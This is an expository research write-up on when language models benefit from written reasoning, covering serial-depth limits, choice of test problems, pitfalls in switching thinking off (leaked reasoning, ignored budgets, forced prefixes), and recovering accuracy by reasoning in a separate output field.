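He and Fan tested the limit on a problem closely related to the cup problem. Each input symbol stood for one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model had to give the combined effect of the sequence. Random guessing is right one time in 60, or 1.7%.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, some to write the running result after every symbol and others to answer directly. The models that wrote their steps were right every time, even on the longest sequences, which had 128 symbols. When the researchers replaced the finished steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. The models trained to answer directly did well only on short sequences, even though training gave them the correct running result at every position.

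| Layers | Symbols tracked correctly without written steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of symbols the models could track, so they must have combined several symbols at a time rather than processing one per layer. Frontier models have many more than eight layers, so if depth were the only limit, they might be able to track sequences far longer than a typical test item.

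In practice, models do much worse than their depth allows. He and Fan gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and the prompt listed the effect of each rotation on every orientation. Without a usable thinking phase, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. Limited serial depth cannot explain this failure, because the models are deep enough for four dependent steps and did equally badly on a version that works like the 60-position dial, where a single pass is enough at any length. More likely, the models had never learned to do this unfamiliar task without writing out the steps.

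The small transformers had a similar problem. On another set of 60 symbols, direct-answer models with four layers reached only 25% on sequences of 128. A fixed-depth solution exists for this set at every length, but training had not produced it. In another experiment, He and Fan trained models to write only every second result, or fewer. These models stayed at the guessing rate, although combining two symbols in one pass should be easy for a network that can track 30. So when a model's direct answers fail, the experiment shows that this model, as trained, needs written steps for the task, but showing that every model would need them takes a separate argument.

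### What the theorems do not show

The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, but benchmark problems are limited in size. Even if a problem type is serial in theory, the test set may contain no instance that needs more serial steps than a large model can perform in its layers. A finding that a problem needs written steps may also not hold for later models that have more layers or use them better.

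The theorems also don't establish much about typical instances. He and Fan distinguish problems where every shallow circuit fails on at least some inputs from problems where every shallow circuit fails on a substantial share of them. On the first kind of problem, a model might answer nearly all randomly chosen questions directly and fail only on rare ones. A benchmark of random questions could then show no benefit from written reasoning, even though the problem is formally serial.

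Memorisation also reduces the number of steps a model needs. Working out 17 × 24 from scratch takes several steps, but a model that has seen the product many times can recall 408 in one. A model that has memorised a whole competition problem can answer it without working through any steps. Two models with the same architecture can therefore need different amounts of text for the same question, depending on their training data.

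The theorems apply equally to the thinking phase and visible reasoning, so on a problem that is too deep for one pass, either can in principle supply the missing steps. He and Fan also prove that once a chain ends, one more pass over the question and the chain can match whatever accuracy the model achieves. Visible steps therefore have little to add after a complete thinking phase. But the theorems give no reason to expect a model to use both equally well, since that depends on its training.

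### Which types of task gain from written reasoning

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2024) combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning helped a lot on mathematics and logic and much less on other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with written reasoning unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Most of the models predate trained thinking phases, so the study is about visible reasoning.

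More recent experiments show a similar pattern, though they differ in the model they used and in how they removed the written reasoning.

| Problems | Model | Change in accuracy from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Qwen3-32B | +82 points (He and Fan) |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | +72.5 points (Luo and colleagues) |
| Mixed mathematics (MATH-500) | Four open models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | +52 to +60 points (He and Fan) |
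| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Gemini Flash 2.0 | +13.5 points (Meincke and colleagues) |
| Law school entrance exam, multiple choice | GPT-5 | About +3.4 points (Ku) |
| Instructions about form and length | Hunyuan-7B | None on average (Senthil Kumar) |

Written steps help most on competition mathematics. He and Fan let the models finish their thinking phase, replaced its content with filler and made them answer at once. Qwen3-32B then solved essentially none of the AIME problems. On MATH-500, which includes easier problems, the four models still solved 13% to 33%, with the largest model doing best. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol probably understates its gain from written steps, because the model wrote hundreds of tokens on many problems even with thinking off.

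These experiments do not establish that the problems are serial. He and Fan say the ceiling for MATH-500 and AIME is unknown, and the rotation test shows that their models can get direct answers wrong for other reasons. The models may also have remembered some of the answers they still got right without their thinking text.

In another of their tests, putting the sentences of the thinking phase in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as deleting all the text. A sentence that states the result is still readable wherever it appears. The order of the steps matters while the model is working out the answer, but this test cannot measure that because it shuffles the text after that work is done.

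Arithmetic problems range from highly parallel to highly sequential. A long list of numbers can be added in parallel, but an expression with many nested brackets has to be worked out from the inside. Wei and colleagues found a similar contrast between single-step and multi-step school problems. A benchmark labelled "arithmetic" could therefore support almost any conclusion about whether a model needs written steps, depending on which problems it includes.

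Recalling a fact usually requires little serial depth. In Lindsey and colleagues' example, a small model combined two linked facts in its activations to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Longer chains of facts could exceed what a model can do this way, and writing down related facts may sometimes help it recall one. But if the model never learned a fact, neither kind of written reasoning can derive it, so such questions only lower the scores in every condition.

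The multiple-choice format is a poor guide to the steps a problem needs. Written steps raised GPT-5's score by only a few points on the law exam, where its direct answers were already about 95% correct. A cup problem could use the same format, with five possible orders as the options. Offering options also raises the accuracy expected from guessing, to 20% with five options, which leaves less room to measure a difference.

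Coding problems need the same care. Predicting a variable's value after a loop is like tracking the cups, because each pass through the loop changes the starting point for the next. Naming the library function that sorts a list is recall. Written reasoning would probably help far more with the loop problem, and a single score for "coding" would hide that difference.

### Rules for choosing problems

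A good test set has adjustable difficulty. The cup problems, for example, could use 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 swaps, with the same wording throughout. The length at which direct answers start to fail then gives an estimate of how many swaps the model can track in its activations. If the researcher tests only one length, a different choice might have reversed the conclusion.

Problems should have a known number of dependent steps, counted from the best parallel method rather than from the lines in a worked solution. It helps to include a matched control with the same length and format but little serial depth, such as the dial. If direct answers fail on long cup problems but not on long dial problems, serial depth is a plausible cause. If they fail on both, as in He and Fan's rotation test, the model probably has trouble with the task or with answering directly. The serial depth of ordinary benchmarks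 is unknown, so any count of their steps is an estimate.

The problems should be new to the model. Five cups allow ten swaps, so there are only 100 sequences of two swaps but 100 million sequences of eight. Randomly generated sequences of eight or more are very unlikely to have appeared in training. Competition problems are harder to replace, and the safest are those published after the model's training data ends. Changing the numbers or names in an old problem helps only partly, because the model may still have learned the method in training.

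Scores also need to be far enough from 0% and 100% to rise or fall. On the cups, a strong model might score 2% with direct answers and 100% with either the thinking phase or visible reasoning alone. That would be clear evidence that it needs to write. But using both could not raise the score above 100%, so the overlap would be at least 98 points, and we could not tell whether the two kinds of reasoning ever add to each other. Longer sequences help if the model makes occasional slips. With a 1% chance of an error at each swap and no lucky corrections, it would get 53% of 64-swap problems right with either kind alone, and the minimum overlap would be only about 4 points.

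Problems can also be too hard. With more than eight rotations, none of the Qwen3 models scored above 7.5% even with its full thinking phase. Scores at that length would differ little between conditions because the model fails in all of them. A small pilot run can help identify the range of difficulty in which written reasoning lets the model solve many, but not nearly all, of the problems.

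## Switching the thinking phase off and checking that it is off

Comparing a model with thinking on and off is informative only if the "off" condition contains no written reasoning. Researchers usually suppress it by using the provider's switch, giving the model a thinking block that is already closed, instructing it to write only the answer, or starting the answer for it. Models can still write out their steps under any of these methods, and restricting the answer can also lower accuracy in ways largely unrelated to reasoning.

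### The provider's switch

Researchers control thinking through a setting in the request they send to the provider, and the setting's effect differs between models from the same company. According to Anthropic, the value "disabled" turns thinking off on Claude Haiku 5.5 only at high effort or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects that value. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* gives "between_tools" as the alternative, but this turns off only the up-front thinking. Google's documentation page *Gemini が考えています* states that thinking cannot be turned off on Gemini 3 Pro. On Gemini 3 Flash, the "minimal" setting makes thinking unlikely but still possible.

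Some models accept a request not to think and then think anyway. This is worse than a rejected request, which does little harm because the researcher sees an error. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asked DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Qwen3 for zero thinking tokens, but they wrote more than 1,000 on average.

### Tokens requested and tokens used

Kraishan tested whether longer thinking weakens cognitive biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, using 30 decision scenarios, seven models and 12,350 requests. The four reasoning models received thinking budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and Kraishan recorded how many thinking tokens they used.

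| Budget requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to its thinking-token budget and used more tokens when allowed more, though it used less than a tenth of the largest budget. The requests went through a gateway that converts token budgets for OpenAI models into effort levels, so three different requests to GPT-5.1 produced the same amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token budget in 79% of its responses, and Qwen3 in 52%.

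No model's biases reliably shrank as it used more thinking tokens. Kraishan analysed the results by tokens used rather than requested budget, because GPT-5.1 did not think for longer even when the budget was eight times larger. Comparing by budget would have wrongly suggested that eight times as much thinking made no difference. The Claude result covers only the range from zero to about 800 tokens, which limits what the study can conclude.

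Thinking-token counts can also miss written reasoning, because they can be zero even if the model has written a full solution in its answer.

### A thinking block closed in advance

With an open-weight model, the researcher can edit the text that the model continues. In Qwen3's non-thinking mode, the software adds an empty thinking block to that text, including the marker that closes it. NoThinking prompting, a technique for saving tokens, also supplies the thinking block in the prompt, but with text already in it.

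Adding an empty thinking block changes only the prompt, so the model can still reason after the closing marker. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a small set of attention heads (parts of the model's attention component) that attend to the empty block and keep Qwen3 in non-thinking mode. The switch is therefore a learned response to a few tokens, and that response can be weak.

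In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions, and had another model classify the responses. With an empty thinking block, 92% to 100% of the responses still contained reasoning in the answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes non-thinking mode in such models as an unstable halfway mode. It attributes the problem to using the same feed-forward parameters for both modes, and proposes separate parameters for each mode.

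The effect of skipping the thinking phase varies a lot between models. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested four open models with and without it and averaged the results over five mathematics and science benchmarks. Without a thinking phase, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 79.7%, but its answers grew from 636 tokens to 4,794, nearly the combined length of its thinking and answers with the phase on. In 60.3% of these responses, it also wrote a second closing marker, as though it were ending a thinking phase. R1-Distill-14B wrote far less without the phase, about 1,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 57.7%.

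Training may explain part of this difference. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning, such as QwQ, often keep reasoning when told to skip to the answer, while models trained to imitate another model's solutions, such as the R1-Distill family, consistently comply.

### Closing markers inserted partway through

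Some methods let the model start thinking, then insert the closing marker early, once its provisional answers look confident or stable. Koh and colleagues tested two such methods and measured how often the model later wrote another closing marker. The average rate was below 3% for R1-Distill-1.5B and Qwen3-14B, but 16% to 28% for R1-Distill-14B and 23% to 34% for QwQ-32B.

In the case examined in detail, R1-Distill-14B on mathematics problems, the model never wrote a second end-of-thinking marker when it had ended its thinking by itself. It rarely did so when the inserted marker had cut off less than a fifth of the thinking, but did so about 40% of the time when the marker had cut off more than nine tenths. The text between the two markers also resembled thinking. It contained a median of 836 tokens and three uses of "Wait", compared with 405 tokens and typically no "Wait" in the text after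 the second marker. The text between the markers tended to be longer when the early exit had removed more thinking.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model attended too weakly to the inserted closing marker, so they added a constant to the marker's attention score at every layer while the model wrote its answer. For R1-Distill-14B with one of the early-exit methods, the share of responses with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 to 667 tokens. Increasing attention to the opening marker or to ordinary nearby tokens did not do this, so the effect was specific to the closing marker. The intervention worked less well on QwQ-32B, which may have learned to write a second marker.

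The continued reasoning was often useful. In the 99 responses to MATH problems where R1-Distill-14B had resumed reasoning, the extra attention lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. A researcher who inserts a marker and assumes that thinking has stopped would credit the shortened thinking phase with answers that the model worked out afterwards.

A missing second marker does not show that the model stopped reasoning. When the researchers prevented R1-Distill-14B from writing one, its answers lengthened to 2,189 tokens. Qwen3-14B never wrote a second marker when it skipped the thinking phase, yet its answers averaged 2,903 tokens.

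### What models write when thinking is off

*Thinking Inertia*, by Lei and colleagues, is the broadest test of these controls. It covers Qwen3 models with 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It uses two benchmarks each for yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The open-ended benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, both consist of mathematics problems.

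| Setting | Thinking switch | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | Nothing |
| Thinking off | Off | Nothing |
| Step by step | Off | An instruction to think step by step |
| Soft | Off | Permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation |
| Strict | Off | An instruction to give the answer directly, without any reasoning |
| Forced prefix | Off | The opening words of the answer, which the model has to continue |

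Lei and colleagues measured the responses in three ways, because neither the length of a response nor the absence of a thinking block shows whether it contains reasoning. The answer-only rate is the share of responses that contain only a readable final answer. Relevance is a similarity score between the question and any text before the answer, and is zero if there is no such text. The explicit inference rate is the share of responses in which that text contains at least one real step, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text contained such a step, without being given the final answer or the name of the model that wrote it. A response with the words "The correct answer is" before its answer would not count as answer-only, but those words would not count as inference either. A single short equation could count as inference.

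| Format | Inference, thinking off | Relevance, thinking off | Inference, strict | Relevance, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice | 45.6% | 0.41 | 5.4% | 0.05 |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 0.85 | 62.0% | 0.55 |

With thinking turned off, models still almost never answered open-ended questions directly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned explicitly in 99.9% of its responses. On yes/no questions, turning thinking off was enough by itself for most models to write only the answer 80% to 100% of the time.

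Visible reasoning returns easily when a model with thinking off is told to work step by step. Without that instruction, Qwen3-32B answered every yes/no question with the answer alone. With it, the model did so on only 38% of the questions in one yes/no benchmark and 6% in the other. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and still mostly wrote just the answer on yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

The inference rates rely on labels from GPT-5.5, so Lei and colleagues had people check a sample of 600 responses from the "thinking off" and "strict" settings. Five annotators each read the 402 responses that contained text before the answer. Their labels agreed with GPT-5.5's on 98.8% of the whole sample. That figure automatically counts the other 198 responses as agreement, but without them it is still about 98%. The annotators found inference in every open-ended response with thinking off and in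 57% under the strict instruction. Their relevance ratings also correlated well with the automatic scores, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Instructions to give only the answer

Models can ignore an answer-only instruction, and some do. On open-ended questions, the strict instruction raised the average answer-only rate from near zero to about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. These averages are much less informative than the results for individual models. They cover five models and exclude Gemini 3 Flash, whose thinking Lei and colleagues could not fully disable.

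| Model | GSM8K: answer-only rate | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: answer-only rate | MATH: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 points | 2.0% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 points | 1.2% | −1.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 points | 26.8% | −6.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 points | 60.9% | −16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | −22.7 points | 99.8% | −28.5 points |

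The models that ignored the instruction lost almost no accuracy, while those that mostly followed it lost 17 to 49 points. The 15-point average therefore understates how much accuracy falls when a model actually omits the steps. On yes/no questions, where the models already wrote few steps, accuracy stayed at about 85%.

A milder instruction can suppress reasoning even when the answer-only rate is zero. Under the soft setting, Qwen3-32B always wrote some text besides the answer on GSM8K, but its accuracy still fell from 93.4% to 51.8%. The text before the answer was evidently too short to include the steps the model needed.

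### Starting the answer for the model

A forced prefix gives the model less choice. Lei and colleagues began the model's response with "The answer is" and the start of a box for the result, and the model had to continue from there. They could do this with the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On open-ended questions, average accuracy fell from 83.8% with thinking off to 32.8% with the forced prefix. The prefix has to be part of the model's own response, because when the researchers put it in the user's message, the models behaved much as they had with thinking merely turned off.

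Models can still write out reasoning steps after a forced prefix. One model wrote a whole calculation inside the answer box. Qwen3-4B filled in the box and then wrote out explicit reasoning in 98.9% of its open-ended responses. Across the four models, about one in six open-ended responses contained a later answer that differed from the first. Lei and colleagues scored only the first answer, because later text cannot have affected it. Many scoring programs use the last answer in a response, so they would have scored answers that came after visible reasoning.

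### The same question in three formats

The three formats also differ in subject, so the contrast between them could be due to the mathematics rather than the format. To separate the two, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote each in two ways. One version gave a proposed answer to be judged correct or incorrect, and the other had no options. They gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off.

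| Format | Accuracy | Answer-only rate | Explicit inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple-choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Open-ended | 52.6% | 0.0% | 90.1% |

The question format alone greatly affects how much the model writes. Checking a proposed answer may be easier than producing one. Accuracies are not directly comparable across formats, because guessing gives 50% on yes/no questions and much less on the others. A study that uses open-ended questions with thinking on but asks for a letter with thinking off would mix the effect of thinking with the effect of the format.

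Subject matters too. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave no answer-only responses to multiple-choice questions on college mathematics, but gave nothing else on public relations.

### How leaked reasoning distorts the comparison

Leaked reasoning distorts results most when it occurs on questions where writing out steps helps, and it usually seems to occur there. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B scored 86% on the college mathematics questions. The strict instruction raised its answer-only rate from 0% to 97% and lowered its accuracy to 66%. On public relations questions, its accuracy was 75.5% with and without the strict instruction.

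In the earlier invented example, direct answers solve 40 of 100 questions, and visible reasoning solves another 30. Suppose the model writes out visible steps on 25 of those 30 when it is meant to answer directly. The "neither" condition then scores 65% instead of 40%, even though three quarters of its responses are direct answers.

| Measure | No leakage | Leakage on 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
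| Accuracy with neither | 40% | 65% |
| Gain from the thinking phase | 40 points | 15 points |
| Gain from visible reasoning | 30 points | 5 points |
| Overlap | 26 points | 1 point |
| Overlap ratio | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Someone who compares only thinking on with thinking off would conclude that the thinking phase adds little and that latent computation accounts for most of the model's performance. In the full four-condition experiment, the same leak hides the overlap, so the thinking phase and visible reasoning look almost independent even though they are close substitutes. But if the model also writes useful steps in its answer in the "thinking phase only" condition, the score there rises towards the score for the condition with both, and visible reasoning looks more redundant than it is.

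The results from Lei and colleagues show how large the error can be. The table averages accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, weighted equally.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Forced prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.2% | 79.5% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1% | 82.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.8% | 85.6% | 40.7% |

The first two columns compare two kinds of written reasoning, because nearly all the "off" responses contained explicit inference. This may be why accuracy was no higher with thinking on. The token limits also differed, and the two smaller models could write only 4,096 tokens with thinking on, which probably cut off some of their solutions. With a forced prefix, accuracy was 43 to 53 points lower than with thinking on.

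Wang and colleagues ran a comparison that depends less on restricting the answer. They trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: one only on responses with thinking, one only on responses without it, and one on a mixture. On MATH-500, the mixed model scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, a difference of 8.7 points. The model trained only with thinking scored 86.7% and the one trained only without it scored 53.1%, a difference of 33.6 points. With thinking off, the mixed model wrote an average of 2,971 tokens, while the model trained without thinking wrote 430. Leakage may not explain all of the mixed model's extra accuracy with thinking off, since training on long solutions may have taught it other skills. But an on/off test of the mixed model would have shown only about a quarter of the difference between the two specialised models.

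Further training can increase the amount of reasoning that leaks into responses when thinking is off. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with thinking off, and its accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses also grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as frequent. When the researchers restored the original values of the small part of the activations that distinguishes the two modes, 75% of the improvement disappeared.

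Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found the same effect with other training methods. They measured the average difference between a model's activations with thinking on and with thinking off, then shifted the trained models' activations back along that direction. In nine trained models that had improved with thinking off, this removed between 42% and 79% of the gain. A model that scores better than its predecessor with thinking off may therefore just be writing out more of its reasoning.

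With open weights, researchers can look for this drift directly. Zhu and colleagues used the original model to calculate how likely each response was after a thinking prompt and after a non-thinking prompt. They then paired the trained model's responses with the original model's non-thinking responses. The trained model's response looked more like thinking in 94% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if training had changed nothing.

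### When the restriction itself does harm

If short answers are unfamiliar to the model, forcing them makes written reasoning look more necessary than it is, which is the opposite of the error that leakage causes.

On yes/no questions, the forced prefix lowered average accuracy by about 9 points, but part of that drop is mechanical. The prefix test used a different mix of questions for the two smaller Qwen3 models. With the two yes/no benchmarks weighted the same way in both settings, none of the three Qwen3 models loses as much as a point. Most of the real decline comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 56%. More than a quarter of its yes/no responses had an empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable answer box, and Lei and colleagues had to count these as wrong. About 77% of its usable responses were correct.

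Easy questions can reveal this sort of formatting trouble, because a restriction should not lower accuracy where the model needs no written steps. They can't show whether the model is unpractised at answering hard mathematics problems immediately. For Qwen3-4B, the leaky "off" score of 79.5% probably overestimates direct-answer accuracy, and the forced score of 18.6% may underestimate it. That range is too wide to be very useful. The GPT-5.4 result is cleaner because the model followed the strict instruction almost every time, although unfamiliarity with answering immediately could still have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

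### Checklist

- Check that the model accepts the request to turn thinking off at the chosen effort level. Record the model version and any gateway between the researcher and the provider.
- Record the thinking tokens for every response, and analyse the results by tokens used, not tokens requested.
- Record the length of the answer as well. Zero thinking tokens and several hundred answer tokens usually mean visible reasoning.
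- Look for reasoning before, inside and after the final answer. If a language model does this, have people check a sample.
- Report the answer-only rate and the explicit inference rate separately for each model, question format and condition.
- Check the "thinking phase only" condition for visible steps too.
- When forcing a prefix, score the first answer and ignore later corrections.
- Use the same question format in every condition.
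- Count unusable answers separately from wrong ones.
- Include some questions that need no written steps. If accuracy falls on these, the restriction itself is probably doing harm.
- Repeat the checks whenever the model changes, including after further training.

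## Moving the reasoning into the visible answer

Turning off the thinking phase can make a model lose most of its accuracy on hard problems, but the model may recover some of it by writing its steps elsewhere. The amount depends on where it writes them. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy when it reasoned in a separate text field, but only a small part when the prompt asked for steps in the ordinary answer.

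### Reasoning in another text field

Luo and colleagues ran closed models with thinking off, with thinking on at high effort, and with thinking off but the reasoning written in another text field of the output. Developers can read this field, but it is separate from the answer a user would normally see, so its use is closer to that of a scratchpad than an explanation.

The 80 mathematics problems came from the student competition HMMT and from a shortlist published by MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. The researchers also used 100 hard programming problems and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, excluding its mathematics questions and those with images. Accuracy drops without thinking, and the last column of the table gives the recovery fraction, the share of that drop that the other field restores.

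| Problems | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Other field | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 0.91 |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.11 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% | 0.91 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.0% | 33.0% | 27.0% | 0.33 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% | 1.25 |
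| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 0.83 |
| Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 0.96 |
| Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 1.00 |
| Code | GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 1.00 |

On mathematics and code, every model regained at least nine tenths of what it had lost with thinking off by reasoning in the visible answer. Sol solved 58 more mathematics problems with thinking on than with thinking off, and reasoning in the visible answer instead gave a gain of 53.

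The text in the other field must have helped Sol find the answers, even if it doesn't describe everything the model computed. If Sol had worked out the answers in its activations and then written plausible justifications for them, it should have solved far more than a quarter of the problems when thinking was off.

Luo and colleagues could not calculate a recovery fraction for GPT-6 Astra because users cannot turn its thinking off, so its direct-answer score is unknown. They instead set it to low effort and had it reason in the other field, where it scored 93.8% on mathematics, compared with 97.5% for its thinking phase at high effort. The recovery fraction would be 0.96 if its direct answers scored 0%, and 0.79 if they scored 80%. Astra also scored 3 points lower in the other field on both Humanity's Last Exam and code.

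The researchers ran the mathematics problems ten times per condition on two open-weight models whose thinking text they could read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 30.5% with thinking off, 70.0% with thinking on and 73.3% with the other field, which gives a recovery fraction of 1.08. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, 89.9% and 84.3% in the same three conditions, which gives a fraction of 0.92.

In both models, the text in the other field also resembled the thinking text. On a standard measure of shared words, where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek's thinking texts for the same problem scored 0.61 on average when compared with each other and 0.54 when compared with text from the other field. Both kinds of text contained similar proportions of planning, calculation, exploration and checking. The models seem to have moved roughly the same reasoning into the other field.

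### How reliable the fractions are

The fractions for Humanity's Last Exam are much less reliable than those for mathematics and code. Opus 4.8's 0.33 is 3 questions out of 9, and one more correct answer in the other field would have made it 0.44. If the conditions are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 9-point gain from thinking runs from about −3 to +21 points, so there may have been no loss to recover. Sonnet 5's 1.25 is based on a gain of 4 questions. For Sol on mathematics, where the gain from thinking was very large, a similar calculation gives a fraction between about 0.8 and 1.0.

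Prompt wording also affects the recovery fractions. Luo and colleagues used a more demanding wording for Sol than for the Claude models, after finding that it made Sol write more. With the default wording, Sol's recovery fraction on mathematics would have been 0.78. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sol scored 10.0% with thinking off in the wording tests. Using that baseline, its recovery fraction is 0.33 with the default wording and 0.87 with the more demanding one. Opus 4.8 used the default wording, so its own 0.33 may be partly a result of the prompt. A study that picks the best wording on the same questions it reports will also tend to overstate recovery somewhat.

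The share of the loss recovered also depends on how much thinking is used for comparison. The other field recovers 0.98 of the loss when compared with Sol's thinking phase at medium effort, where Sol solved 92.5% of the mathematics problems, and 1.23 when compared with low effort.

Reasoning that leaks into the "thinking off" condition is less of a problem here than in most comparisons. Leakage raises the baseline, which lowers the loss and the recovery by the same number of points. When the other field scores below the thinking phase, the fraction recovered is therefore too low. Even if Sol's true direct-answer score on mathematics were zero, the fraction would rise only from 0.91 to 0.94. Under the same assumption, the fraction for Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam would rise from 0.33 to 0.82, which is another reason to put little weight on that figure.

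None of this extends automatically to newer Claude models. The method failed on Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### A plain request for visible steps

Luo and colleagues also tried the simplest way to move the reasoning, which was to turn Sol's thinking off and ask it to work through the problem step by step in its ordinary answer. On the 33 HMMT problems, this raised accuracy from 39.4% (13 problems) to 60.6% (20 problems). In the other field, Sol solved 84.8% of the same problems with the default wording and 93.9% with the more demanding wording.

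On HMMT, the plain request recovered between 0.35 and 0.39 of the loss. The thinking phase missed two of all 80 mathematics problems, and the exact figure depends on how many of those two were from HMMT. The totals imply that the plain request recovered a smaller share on the 47 shortlist problems, where the number solved rose only from 7 to 9. Over all 80 problems, it recovered 0.16 of the loss.

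The size of the improvement on HMMT is uncertain because there are only 33 problems, and a rough 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 45 points. The gap between 60.6% in the ordinary answer and 93.9% in the other field is clearer, with an interval of about 15 to 52 points.

The next table compares Sol's results on all 80 problems, with the mean number of tokens in each condition.

| Where Sol wrote its reasoning | Wording or effort | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
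|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | No request for steps | 25.0% | 442 |
| Ordinary answer | Plain request | 36.3% | 906 |
| Ordinary answer | More demanding request | 36.3% | 670 |
| Other field | Default wording | 81.3% | 1,940 |
| Other field | More demanding wording | 91.3% | 3,481 |
| Thinking phase | Low effort | 78.8% | 1,599 |
| Thinking phase | Medium effort | 92.5% | 3,403 |
| Thinking phase | High effort | 97.5% | 5,526 |

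The data do not support weak prompt wording as the explanation for the poor result in the ordinary answer. With the demanding wording in the request for visible steps, Sol's accuracy stayed at 36.3% and its answers were shorter than with the plain request. In the other field, the same kind of wording raised accuracy by 10 points and added about 1,500 tokens.

Wording can still matter a lot in other settings. Anthropic tested a separate reasoning field on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, using simulated customer-service conversations. On the harder set, airline bookings, the model completed 37.0% of the tasks with neither the field nor its thinking phase, and 57.0% with the field and a prompt with examples of how to reason. Without those examples, the field performed about as well as the thinking phase. Only the field was tested with the examples, so the result does not show that the field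 was a better place to reason. Anthropic has since recommended the thinking phase over the separate field in most cases.

Sol may have learned in training to keep its answers short and tidy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes the model as more concise by default than GPT-5.5. Luo and colleagues found that Sol's visible responses were mostly organised solutions, and one response they reproduce has a numbered list of cases with headings. The text that models wrote in the other field is messier. On one geometry problem it includes the line "Wait that's not right, let's redo", while the final answers to that problem present a finished derivation directly.

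Once a model has worked out how to solve a problem, it can easily write a clean derivation. If it starts writing one before then, it has to commit to an approach early and has little room to try alternatives. This would explain why asking for more detail did not help. Sol may have taken the request to mean a fuller explanation rather than more exploration.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody has compared Sol with a version trained to write longer answers. A simple further test would be to repeat the request with GPT-5.6's verbosity setting on high. If answers of several thousand tokens still scored around 36%, brevity would not be the main cause.

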